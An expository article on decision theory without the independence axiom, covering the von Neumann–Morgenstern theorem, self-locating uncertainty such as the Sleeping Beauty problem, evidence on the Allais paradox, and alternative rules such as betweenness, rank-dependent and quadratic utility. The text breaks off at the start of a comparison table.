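# Decision theory without the independence axiom, and whether other axioms fix a unique theory for agents with copies

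## The independence axiom and problems with copies of the agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will follow from its choices. Under the standard account, expected utility theory, each possible outcome has a number called its utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern put the theory on its modern footing by proving that any agent whose preferences obey a few axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The proof relies most heavily on the independence axiom, which economists and philosophers have argued over since the early 1950s.

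The independence axiom applies to choices whose outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and a coin toss will decide whether it gets its pick of the two or has to go to Amsterdam. By independence, the agent should still pick Cardiff, because its pick makes no difference if the coin sends it to Amsterdam. This reasoning relies on only one face of the coin coming up. But if an agent has an exact copy in the next room, or wakes twice with no memory of the first waking, two situations that it cannot tell apart may both be real. In the LessWrong forum post *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Wei Dai (2009) argued that independence does not make sense for this kind of uncertainty.

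### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. A sure outcome counts as a lottery too, with all the probability in one place. If A and C are lotteries and p is a probability, pA + (1−p)C is the lottery that runs A with probability p and C otherwise. The four axioms constrain the agent's ranking of all lotteries:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
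- Transitivity: an agent that finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse. No outcome is so bad that every chance of it, however small, spoils a lottery.
- Independence: the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p above 0.

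The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, for some utility function u, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* proves it for any finite set of outcomes. The proof is short and can be followed using an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), in which an agent ranks Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff highest.

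Consider lotteries that give Cardiff with probability t and Amsterdam otherwise. Independence implies that an agent that prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam also prefers a higher t to a lower one. Continuity then implies that any other lottery is exactly as good as one of these for a single value of t, which we call its score. Suppose the agent finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, so Bangkok scores 3/4. Now take a lottery with a 10% chance of Amsterdam, 60% of Bangkok and 30% of Cardiff. By independence, replacing Bangkok with the equally good 3/4 chance of Cardiff leaves the lottery as good as before. The chance of Cardiff is then 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75, so the lottery scores 0.75. This is also its expected utility when Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff have utilities 0, 3/4 and 1.

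The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, then Bangkok gets 4. Any two utility functions for the same preferences differ only in their zero point and their unit, like two temperature scales. The preferences do fix the ratios of differences in utility. For this agent, the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff.

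The definition of a lottery also assumes that a gamble played in two stages is equivalent to the single probability distribution it leads to, so the agent cares only about final outcomes and their overall chances. MIT OpenCourseWare builds this assumption into the framework, while Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, lists it as a separate axiom called Reduction. The assumption matters little for a single choice, but it matters a good deal once an agent can choose again between the stages.

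### The triangle of lotteries

Lotteries over three outcomes can be drawn on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the chance of the worst outcome, Amsterdam, and the vertical axis shows the chance of the best, Cardiff. The remaining probability is Bangkok's chance. Every lottery is then a point in a triangle whose corners are sure Bangkok at (0, 0), sure Amsterdam at (1, 0) and sure Cardiff at (0, 1). Economists call it the Machina triangle, after Mark Machina. Moving up or to the left improves a lottery, because it shifts probability from a worse outcome to a better one. A mixture of two lotteries lies on the line segment between them.

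An indifference curve joins lotteries that the agent finds equally good. Under independence these curves are straight. If L and M are equally good, independence implies that mixing each with M in the same proportion gives equally good lotteries, so pL + (1−p)M is as good as pM + (1−p)M, which is M. Every point on the segment from L to M is therefore as good as M. In the holiday example, Bangkok for certain, at (0, 0), is as good as the 3/4 chance of Cardiff, at (1/4, 3/4). The lottery with chances of 10%, 60% and 30% is at (0.1, 0.3), on the line between them, and the calculation above gave it the same score.

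The curves are also parallel. Mixing both ends of that line half and half with sure Amsterdam moves (0, 0) to (1/2, 0) and (1/4, 3/4) to (5/8, 3/8). Each point moves halfway to the Amsterdam corner, so the new segment also has slope 3, and independence implies that its two ends are equally good. Mixing in other proportions, and with Cardiff instead of Amsterdam, covers the rest of the triangle with lines of slope 3.

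EconPort's *Indifference curves and the "Fanning-Out" hypothesis* gives the general formula for the slope of the indifference lines, which is the utility difference between the middle and worst outcomes divided by the utility difference between the best and middle outcomes. If the outcomes are sums of money, a risk-averse agent's lines are steeper than the lines of equal average payout, and a risk-seeking agent's lines are flatter. Expected utility theory therefore allows any degree of risk aversion. Independence only requires the slope to be the same everywhere in the triangle, which Maurice Allais's well-known choice problems put in doubt.

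Completeness, transitivity and continuity guarantee a continuous score even without independence. This score is a function V that assigns each lottery a number, changes only slightly when the probabilities change slightly, and is higher for better lotteries. The result requires a somewhat stronger form of continuity, in which, for any given lottery, the set of lotteries at least as good as it and the set of those at most as good both contain their boundaries. The three axioms don't otherwise restrict the shape of V. Its indifference curves may bend, or be steep in one corner and flat in another. Only the order of V's values matters, so the square or the logarithm of a positive score would describe the same agent equally well.

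For example, let V be the chance of Cardiff minus the square of the chance of Amsterdam. V is continuous, and it rises whenever probability moves from a worse city to a better one. Bangkok for certain scores 0, and so does a lottery with chances of 1/2 for Amsterdam, 1/4 for Bangkok and 1/4 for Cardiff, since 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. An even mixture of the two has a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam and a 1/8 chance of Cardiff, so it scores 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16. The agent finds the two lotteries equally good but would rather toss a coin between them than have either, a pattern that no utility function for the three cities produces.

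It can be quite reasonable to value the coin toss itself. Schwarz discusses a case of Machina's in which a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would slightly rather give it to Ben than to Abbie, but she would most like to toss a fair coin for it. Independence requires her to rank the coin toss between the two direct gifts, below giving the treat to Ben. Schwarz thinks it absurd to claim that a rational agent cannot value fairness.

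Defenders of expected utility can answer that the outcomes are badly described. Ben getting the treat through a fair toss is a different outcome from Ben getting it because his mother favours him. With four outcomes instead of two, her preferences fit the formula again. This answer works here because the mother cares about the difference. But if defenders may always redescribe the outcomes after seeing the preferences, they can rescue the axiom from any counterexample, and it no longer rules anything out.

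There are two main arguments for independence. The first, from the holiday example, is that only one branch of a lottery becomes real, so the agent's ranking of what it might get in that branch should not depend on what it would have got in another. The second, from MIT OpenCourseWare, treats the axiom as a condition of consistency over time. An agent that obeys it will not change its mind between A and B once the coin has landed and C is no longer possible. Both arguments assume that the branches are mutually exclusive.

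### Uncertainty about where or when one is

Most uncertainty is about what the world is like. Someone about to see a coin toss does not know whether the world is one where the coin lands heads or tails. Milano (2018), in *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, contrasts this with self-locating uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where, when or who one is in the world. A sailor with a perfect map and a broken positioning system may know everything about the region except where he is in it. Philosophers describe this kind of uncertainty using centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with a marked place, time or individual inside it, so two centred worlds can share the same possible world and differ only in the mark.

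The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) introduced to many philosophers. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking a drug makes her forget it, so all the wakings feel the same to her. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

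Elga's answer is 1/3. When Beauty wakes, she might be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, since the world and her experience would be the same either way. So she should be equally confident in the two tails situations. The researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday evening, after the first waking. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she would be judging a fair coin that had yet to be tossed, and should give heads a probability of 1/2. So she should be equally confident in heads and Monday and in tails and Monday. The three probabilities are therefore equal, and since they must add up to 1, each is 1/3.

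David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Beauty gave heads 1/2 before she fell asleep, and he argued that waking tells her nothing new about the coin because she knew she would wake whatever happened. On his view, she should give each of the two tails situations 1/4. He disagreed with Elga about what she should believe on learning that it is Monday. Lewis held that she should then raise her confidence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3, even if the coin has not been tossed yet.

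Elga agrees that Beauty learns nothing new about what the world is like. Unlike Lewis, he holds that her confidence in heads may still change, because her place in time was irrelevant to the coin before the experiment but is relevant when she wakes. If it is Tuesday, the coin cannot have landed heads.

For decision theory, Beauty's two wakings after tails matter more than her credence in heads. She has the same evidence on both days, so if she chooses by a fixed rule, she will make the same choice twice. This puts her in the same position as two copies of one agent in identical rooms. A probability distribution over her three possible wakings is also not a lottery in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because only one outcome of a lottery occurs, whereas Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday if the coin lands tails.

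### The three parts of a decision theory

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes lotteries as given. An agent with an actual decision to make must choose acts, often several in a row, so a complete decision theory must also specify which lottery each act leads to. Such a theory has three parts.

The evaluation rule is the formula that scores a lottery or other prospect. Expected utility is one such rule, and the function V above is another. The independence axiom applies only to the evaluation rule.

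The supposition rule determines which prospect goes with which act. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what would follow if the agent performed it, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what the agent should expect on learning that it performs that act. Suppose that a hidden lesion makes people smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the evidential theory, smoking is worse because it is evidence of the lesion. On the causal theory, this evidence is irrelevant because smoking does not affect whether the smoker has the lesion. The difference is especially important for agents with copies, since an agent that presses a button has excellent evidence that its copy is pressing the same button, though its own press does not cause the copy's. Both theories, in their usual forms, maximise expected utility,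 so they do not differ over independence.

The dynamic rule relates a plan made earlier to choices made later. An agent may decide afresh at each point, using the information it has then. Under resolute choice, it chooses a whole plan in advance and carries it out without choosing again. Under updateless choice, it chooses a whole policy from a standpoint before any observation. A policy assigns an act or a randomised act to every situation the agent could face. These methods often recommend the same acts for an agent that satisfies the independence axiom and faces only ordinary uncertainty about the world. They can recommend different acts in Sleeping Beauty and related problems, among other cases.

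Someone who doubts that independence applies to Beauty's wakings could replace expected utility with another rule. They could instead keep expected utility but change what it evaluates, applying it only to whole policies chosen on Sunday night, when Beauty still knows what day it is.

### What a unique theory can mean

A representation theorem proves that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described by a formula of a certain form. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem yields a unique theory in one sense, since only one form of evaluation rule fits its axioms, but it does not determine what to choose. Suppose two agents both prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam. The first finds Bangkok as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, while the second finds it only as good as a 1/4 chance of Cardiff and a 3/4 chance of Amsterdam. Offered Bangkok for certain or an even chance of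 Cardiff or Amsterdam, the first takes Bangkok and the second takes the gamble. Both satisfy all four axioms and follow the same form of rule, but with different utilities.

In many problems the agent also has to supply the probabilities. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that both a utility function and a probability function can be recovered from the preferences of an agent who satisfies his axioms, but two such agents can assign quite different probabilities to the same events. In the later theory of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, even one agent's preferences do not determine a single probability function (Steele and Stefánsson 2025, *Notes to Decision Theory*).

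Philosophers also disagree about how to interpret such a theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two readings: either an agent's probabilities and utilities come first and determine what it should prefer, or its preferences come first and the probabilities and utilities summarize them. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, calls the second reading the orthodox one and objects that a representation theorem doesn't guarantee that the probability function built from an agent's preferences matches what the agent believes. This objection has some force for Sleeping Beauty, because a theorem might derive the number 1/3 from the bets she accepts without settling how confident she is, or should be, that the coin landed heads.

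Two agents can make the same choices while disagreeing about both the probability of an event and how to value an act. Suppose Sleeping Beauty must choose among bets and takes the same one at every waking. A bet is worth x to her if the coin landed heads, and y at each of her two wakings if it landed tails. If she gives heads probability 1/3 and counts only the payoff of the present waking, she values the bet at x/3 + 2y/3. If she gives heads probability 1/2 and counts the payoffs of both tails wakings, she values it at x/2 + y. The second value is always 1.5 times the first, so she ranks all such bets in the same order either way.

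An axiom could thus single out one recommended policy for every problem with copies and still leave both the probabilities and the rule undetermined. Fixing both the beliefs and the rule is a stronger result and requires stronger assumptions. Someone who claims that certain axioms lead to a unique decision theory may have proved any of three things: that the rule has a certain form, that the agent should follow a certain policy, or that it should hold certain beliefs and act on them by a certain rule.

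That leaves two questions. What mathematical structure do an agent's preferences still have if they violate independence or obey only a weaker version of it? And could another axiom replace independence and single out one decision theory for agents who may have copies, lose their memories or live in a branching world?

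## What preferences over lotteries look like without independence (1953 to 2015)

Completeness, transitivity and continuity allow nearly any continuous score V, and adding independence narrows the choice to expected utility. Replacing independence with any of several weaker axioms gives a family of formulas wider than expected utility but much narrower than the set of all continuous functions. Economists proposed most of these axioms in the 1980s, largely to account for a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

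### The Allais choices

The agent chooses once between A and B, and once between C and D:

- A: $1 million for certain.
- B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. They don't want to swap a sure million for a gamble that might leave them with nothing. In the second choice they will probably get nothing anyway, so they accept a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize. Allais used the example to argue that reasonable people can depart from expected utility theory. From the late 1970s, economists mostly treated it as evidence about how people actually choose.

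No utility function fits this pattern. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. An expected utility maximiser who prefers A to B has

u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀, and so 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

If the same agent prefers D to C, then

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, and so 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. Choosing B and C leads to the same contradiction with the signs reversed. An expected utility maximiser with a strict preference must choose either A and C or B and D.

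Let G be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. A gives an 11% chance of $1 million and B an 11% chance of G, and both give $1 million in the remaining 89% of cases. C and D are the same as A and B, except that they give nothing in the remaining 89%. Independence makes the shared 89% irrelevant, so both choices depend only on whether $1 million is better than G, and preferring A to B but D to C violates the axiom. Economists call this pattern the common-consequence effect, because the two options in each choice share a consequence.

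In the triangle of lotteries, with the chance of nothing on the horizontal axis and the chance of $5 million on the vertical axis, A is at (0, 0), B at (0.01, 0.10), C at (0.89, 0) and D at (0.90, 0.10). The segments AB and CD both have slope 10. An agent that prefers A to B has indifference curves steeper than this near A, and one that prefers D to C has flatter curves near C. The curves of someone who chooses A and D therefore spread apart, which economists call fanning out. Choosing B and C corresponds to fanning in.

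### How common the pattern is

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the effect is fragile. Results varied widely in an earlier version of their dataset, which had 83 experiments and 9,152 observations. John Conlisk (1989) gave 236 people the choices with hypothetical prizes in the millions. About 44% chose A and D, 7% chose B and C, and the rest chose consistently with expected utility. When he described the same lotteries to another group as three-step procedures, only 11% chose A and D, while 17% chose B and C. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012) paid 74 students real money, with a top prize worth about $28, and 92% chose consistently with expected utility.

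Some experiments found a strong effect in the opposite direction. In Allais's version, B takes 11 percentage points of probability from A's middle prize and moves 10 to the top prize and 1 to nothing. When experimenters split the moved probability about evenly between the top prize and nothing, more people choose B and C. In the most extreme case that Blavatskyy and colleagues list, 56% of 155 participants chose B and C and only 3% chose A and D. Over all their data, the Allais pattern was about three times as common as its reverse when the money was imaginary, and slightly less common than its reverse when the money was real. It is hard to say how much of this difference comes from real payment itself, because experiments with very large prizes almost never pay them out.

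In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) sorted the 81 experiments by the probabilities they used. In the 34 that used Allais's probabilities, the share of people choosing the Allais pattern was on average 17 percentage points higher than the share choosing its reverse. In the other 47, the reverse was more common by 3 points. They then ran an online experiment with 2,102 participants and 20 combinations of probabilities, and again found the Allais pattern near Allais's probabilities and its reverse across much of the remaining range.

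A related dispute concerns Allais's second problem. In the version now usually used, people choose first between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so independence again requires the same choice both times. Many people take the sure $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000, which economists call the common-ratio effect. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) examined 143 experimental designs from 39 articles and found that this effect also depends on the design.

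In 2024 McGranaghan's group argued that much of this evidence could come from mistakes. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so a given amount of random error affects the second choice more. People who maximise expected utility but sometimes err could then appear to switch preferences. The group asked people to state the prize at which two options became equally good, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that errors can distort these stated prizes too. They suggest checking only whether the majority choice changes between the two problems. By this test, 41% of the 143 earlier experiments show the common-ratio effect and 7% show its reverse, compared with 10% each in the 2024 data. The effect therefore seems real for the probabilities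 experimenters have traditionally chosen, but it is not a general feature of how people treat risk.

None of this settles whether choosing A and D is rational. Some defenders of expected utility predicted that people would correct themselves once someone explained the mistake, but *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations* (Machina 1985) cites two experimental studies as fairly convincing evidence that they don't. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* defends the Allais pattern by arguing that the shared 89% chance pays a million in the first choice and nothing in the second, so an agent that cares about its whole exposure to risk has a reason to treat the two choices differently. The post also takes the large number of theories without independence as a sign that the axiom is too strong. This argument is weak because economists designed many of those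 theories to fit the experiments.

### Smooth preferences and local utility functions

*Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (Machina 1982) drops independence and assumes only that preferences are smooth, meaning that V is differentiable in the probabilities. Indifference curves may then bend but cannot have kinks. Any smooth curve looks straight under enough magnification, so an agent with smooth preferences ranks small changes to a lottery almost exactly as an expected utility maximiser would. The utility function in this approximation depends on the lottery, and Machina calls it the local utility function.

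For lotteries over a finite list of outcomes, the local utility U(xᵢ; p) of outcome xᵢ at lottery p is the rate at which V changes as the probability of xᵢ rises. If q is a lottery close to p, then

V(q) − V(p) ≈ (q₁ − p₁)U(x₁; p) + (q₂ − p₂)U(x₂; p) + …

In the holiday example, the score is the chance of Cardiff minus the square of the chance of Amsterdam. If the current chance of Amsterdam is a, the local utilities are 1 for Cardiff, 0 for Bangkok and −2a for Amsterdam. When a is zero, moving a tiny chance from Bangkok to Amsterdam barely lowers the score. When a is 1/2, an extra 1% chance of Amsterdam cancels an extra 1% chance of Cardiff. The slope formula for the triangle gives 2a, so the indifference curves get steeper from left to right. They therefore fan in, and this agent could not choose A and D in a problem with the same structure as Allais's.

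Machina shows that much of the usual analysis of risk carries over if one checks every local utility function instead of a single global one. An agent always prefers to shift probability to larger sums of money if and only if all its local utility functions increase with money. It dislikes every increase in spread that leaves the average unchanged if and only if they are all concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. The local functions together determine V, which can be recovered by adding up the small changes along a path from one lottery to another.

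A further condition is that the agent's local utility function becomes more risk-averse as the lottery improves. This condition implies the common-consequence effect, the common-ratio effect and two other violations that experimenters had found. It also makes the indifference curves in the triangle steepest towards the upper left and flatter towards the lower right. Experiments in which most people choose B and C are evidence against this condition but not against smoothness, which allows the curves to fan in, fan out or do some of each. Expected utility is the special case where every lottery has the same local utility function.

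### Betweenness

Betweenness keeps part of independence. If an agent prefers A to B, it must rank any mixture of the two below A and above B, and if it finds A and B equally good, it must find every mixture of them equally good too. Independence also applies when A and B are each mixed with an unrelated third lottery, but betweenness does not. Indifference curves are still straight under betweenness, because the argument for that used only mixtures of two equally good lotteries. They may have different slopes, because the argument that they are parallel used a third lottery.

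The simplest such rule is weighted utility, which Soo Hong Chew axiomatised in 1983. Each outcome has a utility u and a positive weight w, and the score is

V = [p₁w(x₁)u(x₁) + p₂w(x₂)u(x₂) + …] / [p₁w(x₁) + p₂w(x₂) + …].

An outcome with weight 2 counts as if it were twice as likely, and the weighted probabilities are then divided by their total so that they add up to 1. Suppose that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 1.15, and that nothing has weight 2 while the two prizes have weight 1. A then scores 1 and B scores 1.005/1.01, or about 0.995. C scores 0.11/1.89, or about 0.058, and D scores 0.115/1.90, or about 0.061. The agent therefore chooses A over B and D over C. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose B and D, because B's expected utility is 1.005 and A's is 1.

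The indifference lines of a weighted utility rule, extended beyond the triangle, all meet at a single point, except under expected utility, where they are parallel. For these numbers the point is at about (−1, −13.3). The line from that point to A has a slope of 13.3 and the line to C has a slope of about 7.1, which are above and below the critical slope of 10.

Eddie Dekel gave the general formula for betweenness in 1986. The score of a lottery is the number v that solves

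p₁u(x₁, v) + p₂u(x₂, v) + … = v.

Each level of value v has its own utility function u(·, v), which the agent uses only for lotteries at that level. A lottery's value is the level v at which its expected utility under u(·, v) equals v. Each indifference line is straight because it comes from a single utility function, and the slope may change from one line to the next because the function does.

Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion (1991) is another special case. An outcome is disappointing if it is worth less than the lottery as a whole. Disappointing outcomes get weight 1 + β, and the others get weight 1. With β = 1 and the utilities above, winning nothing is the only disappointing outcome in the four Allais lotteries, so the scores are the same as before. The two rules differ for lotteries worth more than $1 million, where winning only $1 million is also disappointing. In Gul's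 theory, with β above 0, the indifference line through the sure million is the steepest. The lines fan out below it and fan in above it.

All these rules make the agent neutral about mixing equally good lotteries, so experiments can test them together. McGranaghan and colleagues compared $27 for certain with a 90% chance of $35, and then with a diluted gamble that gives $27 with probability 90%, $35 with probability 9% and nothing otherwise. The diluted gamble mixes the other two options, with 90% weight on the sure $27. By betweenness, anyone who prefers the sure $27 to the original gamble should also prefer it to the diluted one. Across their 20 combinations of probabilities, participants were on average more willing to take the diluted gamble than the original. Earlier direct tests also found frequent violations of betweenness, but in some, people liked mixtures, and in others, they disliked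 them.

### Rank-dependent and risk-weighted utility

John Quiggin (1982) and Menahem Yaari (1987) weakened independence differently. In their theories, an agent may weight an outcome more or less depending on its rank among the possible outcomes, from worst to best. Independence holds only among prospects whose outcomes are ranked in the same order.

This exempts the Allais choices, which can be described as a draw of one ticket from 100 numbered tickets. In A, every ticket pays $1 million. In B, ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2 to 90 pay $1 million and tickets 91 to 100 pay $5 million. If tickets 2 to 90 instead pay nothing in both options, A becomes C and B becomes D. Full independence forbids any change of preference, because A and B pay the same on those tickets, and so do C and D. But ticket 1 pays less than tickets 2 to 90 in B and more than them in C. The order of the tickets by payoff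 isn't the same in all four prospects, so the weaker axiom doesn't apply.

To state the formula, list the outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the chance of getting xᵢ or something better. Then

V = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent is certain to get at least the worst outcome, so its utility counts in full. Each step up to the next better outcome adds the gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that better outcome and r is an increasing function with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. In Yaari's version, u is the amount of money, so the agent's entire attitude to risk comes from r.

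Suppose nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p². The Allais lotteries then score:

- A: 1.
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. The chance of reaching $1 million or more is the same as the chance of reaching $5 million, so both improvements have weight 0.01.

The agent chooses A and D. Under expected utility, B would have scored 1.09, well above A. Squaring the probabilities roughly doubles the loss due to the 1% chance of nothing, from 0.01 to 0.0199, and cuts the gain due to the 10% chance of the larger prize from 0.10 to 0.01.

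With these parameters the score is the squared distance from the corner of the triangle where the agent is certain to get nothing, so the indifference curves are circular arcs centered on that corner. One arc passes through the sure million at (0, 0) and through (0.2, 0.6), a lottery with a 60% chance of $5 million, a 20% chance of $1 million and a 20% chance of nothing. Both score 1. An even mixture is at (0.1, 0.3), inside the arc, and scores 0.90. This agent would pay to avoid a coin toss between two lotteries that it finds equally good. If r were the square root instead of the square, the curves would bend the other way and the agent would prefer the coin toss to either lottery.

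Psychologists who use such formulas, notably Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in their cumulative prospect theory of 1992, treat the weights as a description of how people respond to chances. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak defended a version of the formula, called risk-weighted expected utility, as a theory of rational choice. Her agent does not mistake a 10% chance for a larger or smaller one. On her account, rational agents have beliefs, desires and a third attitude, which is how far they take a chance of doing well to make up for a chance of doing badly. The probability of each outcome and its value taken by itself do not determine that trade-off, so a rational agent may set it through r.

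Defenders of expected utility object that the utility of an outcome should already include everything good or bad about it. Once it does, they see no reason why an outcome should count for more just because the alternatives are better. Buchak answers that agents can reasonably care about features of the whole gamble that no single outcome has, such as how bad its worst case is or how widely its outcomes spread. The two sides therefore disagree about whether an agent's utilities must already include such concerns. It is a separate question, about choice over time, whether her agent can avoid money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave it worse off for certain.

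### Mixture symmetry and quadratic utility

Chew, Epstein and Segal (1991), in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility*, weakened betweenness further. Their axiom states that if L and M are equally good, a mixture with 30% L and 70% M is as good as one with 70% L and 30% M, and similarly for every other proportion. Betweenness implies this, since it makes both mixtures as good as L. But mixture symmetry also lets the agent find both of them better than L, or both worse. With continuity and a preference for better outcomes, it leads to a score that has the betweenness form on part of the triangle and is quadratic in the probabilities elsewhere. The quadratic form is

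V = the sum, over all pairs i and j, of pᵢpⱼφ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where φ is a symmetric function, so that φ(x, y) = φ(y, x).

V can be read as the average score φ(x, y) of two independent draws, x and y, from the lottery. If φ(x, y) is the average of u(x) and u(y), the second draw makes no difference and V is ordinary expected utility. If φ(x, y) is the smaller of u(x) and u(y), V is the expected utility of the worse of the two draws. The chance that both draws reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does, so this is the rank-dependent rule with r(p) = p². The Allais calculation above is therefore also an example of quadratic utility.

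The holiday score is also quadratic, because it includes the squared chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok and one risky lottery each scored 0, and their even mixture scored 1/16. If the risky lottery's share in the mixture is t, the score is (t − t²)/4. This is highest at t = 1/2 and equals 3/64 at both t = 1/4 and t = 3/4, as mixture symmetry requires. Any quadratic score satisfies mixture symmetry, because a quadratic function with equal values at two points is symmetric about the point halfway between them. The indifference curves in the triangle are conic sections, such as circles and parabolas, with straight lines as a special case.

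Quadratic utility can also represent the mother who has one treat for two children and wants to toss a coin for it. Let φ be 0 if both draws give the treat to Abbie, 1 if both give it to Ben, and 5 if the draws differ. Giving Abbie the treat for certain then scores 0, giving it to Ben for certain scores 1, and tossing a fair coin scores 2.75. With these numbers she would prefer a slightly unfair coin that gives Ben the treat 5 times out of 9. A rank-dependent rule cannot represent her preferences, because with only two outcomes it always ranks lotteries by the chance of the better outcome.

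Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, applied a similar idea to societies. John Harsanyi had argued that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities, partly from the premise that society's preferences satisfy independence. Critics objected that this premise makes the fairness of a procedure irrelevant. Epstein and Segal replaced it and derived a quadratic measure of social welfare under which drawing lots can be strictly better than choosing a winner directly.

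In *The Projective Independence Axiom*, Chew, Epstein and Segal (1994) identified a single axiom that, together with continuity and monotonicity assumptions, allows only weighted utility and quadratic utility. Betweenness distinguishes the two. McGranaghan and colleagues found that no leading theory fitted their data, so they proposed a quadratic rule in which people trade off the total chance of winning something against how much they expect the winnings to be worth.

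### Negative certainty independence

Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Pietro Ortoleva (2015) built a theory on the idea that violations of independence come from an attraction to certainty. Suppose an agent finds a lottery L at least as good as a sure sum x. By their axiom, negative certainty independence, it must then find pL + (1−p)M at least as good as px + (1−p)M, for every lottery M and every probability p. Mixing x with another lottery removes the advantage of certainty, so it should not make the agent favor x over L. But an agent that prefers x to L may still prefer the mixture containing L to the one containing x.

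The corresponding rule is cautious expected utility. The agent has a set of utility functions for money. For each function, it calculates the lottery's certainty equivalent, which is the sure sum whose utility equals the lottery's expected utility. It then values the lottery at the lowest of these sums. The probabilities stay fixed, unlike in maxmin expected utility, which takes the minimum over probability distributions.

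Suppose the agent has two such functions. One is the square root of the winnings in millions of dollars. The other is the winnings up to $1 million plus 2% of anything beyond that, so $5 million counts as $1.08 million. A, the sure million, is worth $1 million by both functions. B is worth about $1.24 million by the first and $998,000 by the second, so the agent values it at $998,000 and prefers A. C is worth $12,100 by the first and $110,000 by the second, while D is worth $50,000 and $108,000. The agent compares the lower figures, $12,100 and $50,000, and prefers D.

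A lottery is at least as good as a given sum if every one of the agent's utility functions ranks it at least as high as that sum. Each of these conditions cuts the triangle along a straight line, and an indifference curve is the boundary of the region that meets all of them. The curve may have several straight pieces that meet at corners, but the curve through a sure outcome is a single straight line. The agent above values a 60% chance of $1 million at $360,000, using the square root, and a one-third chance of $5 million also at $360,000, using the other function. An even mixture of the two is worth about $452,000, because the function that gives one lottery its low value gives the other a higher value.

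The axiom allows the choice of A and D but rules out a strict preference for B and C, so the experiments in which a majority chose B and C count against it as a description of behaviour. It also rules out a preference for mixing a sure sum with a gamble, which McGranaghan's group observed.

### Preferences for mixtures and what remains open

An agent that strictly prefers a mixture of options to each option alone has a reason to randomise even if no opponent is trying to predict it. The theories differ over whether they allow this preference, and each theorem leaves part of the agent's preferences unspecified.

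| Rule | Can an agent strictly prefer a mixture to both components? | What the theorem leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | No | The utility function |
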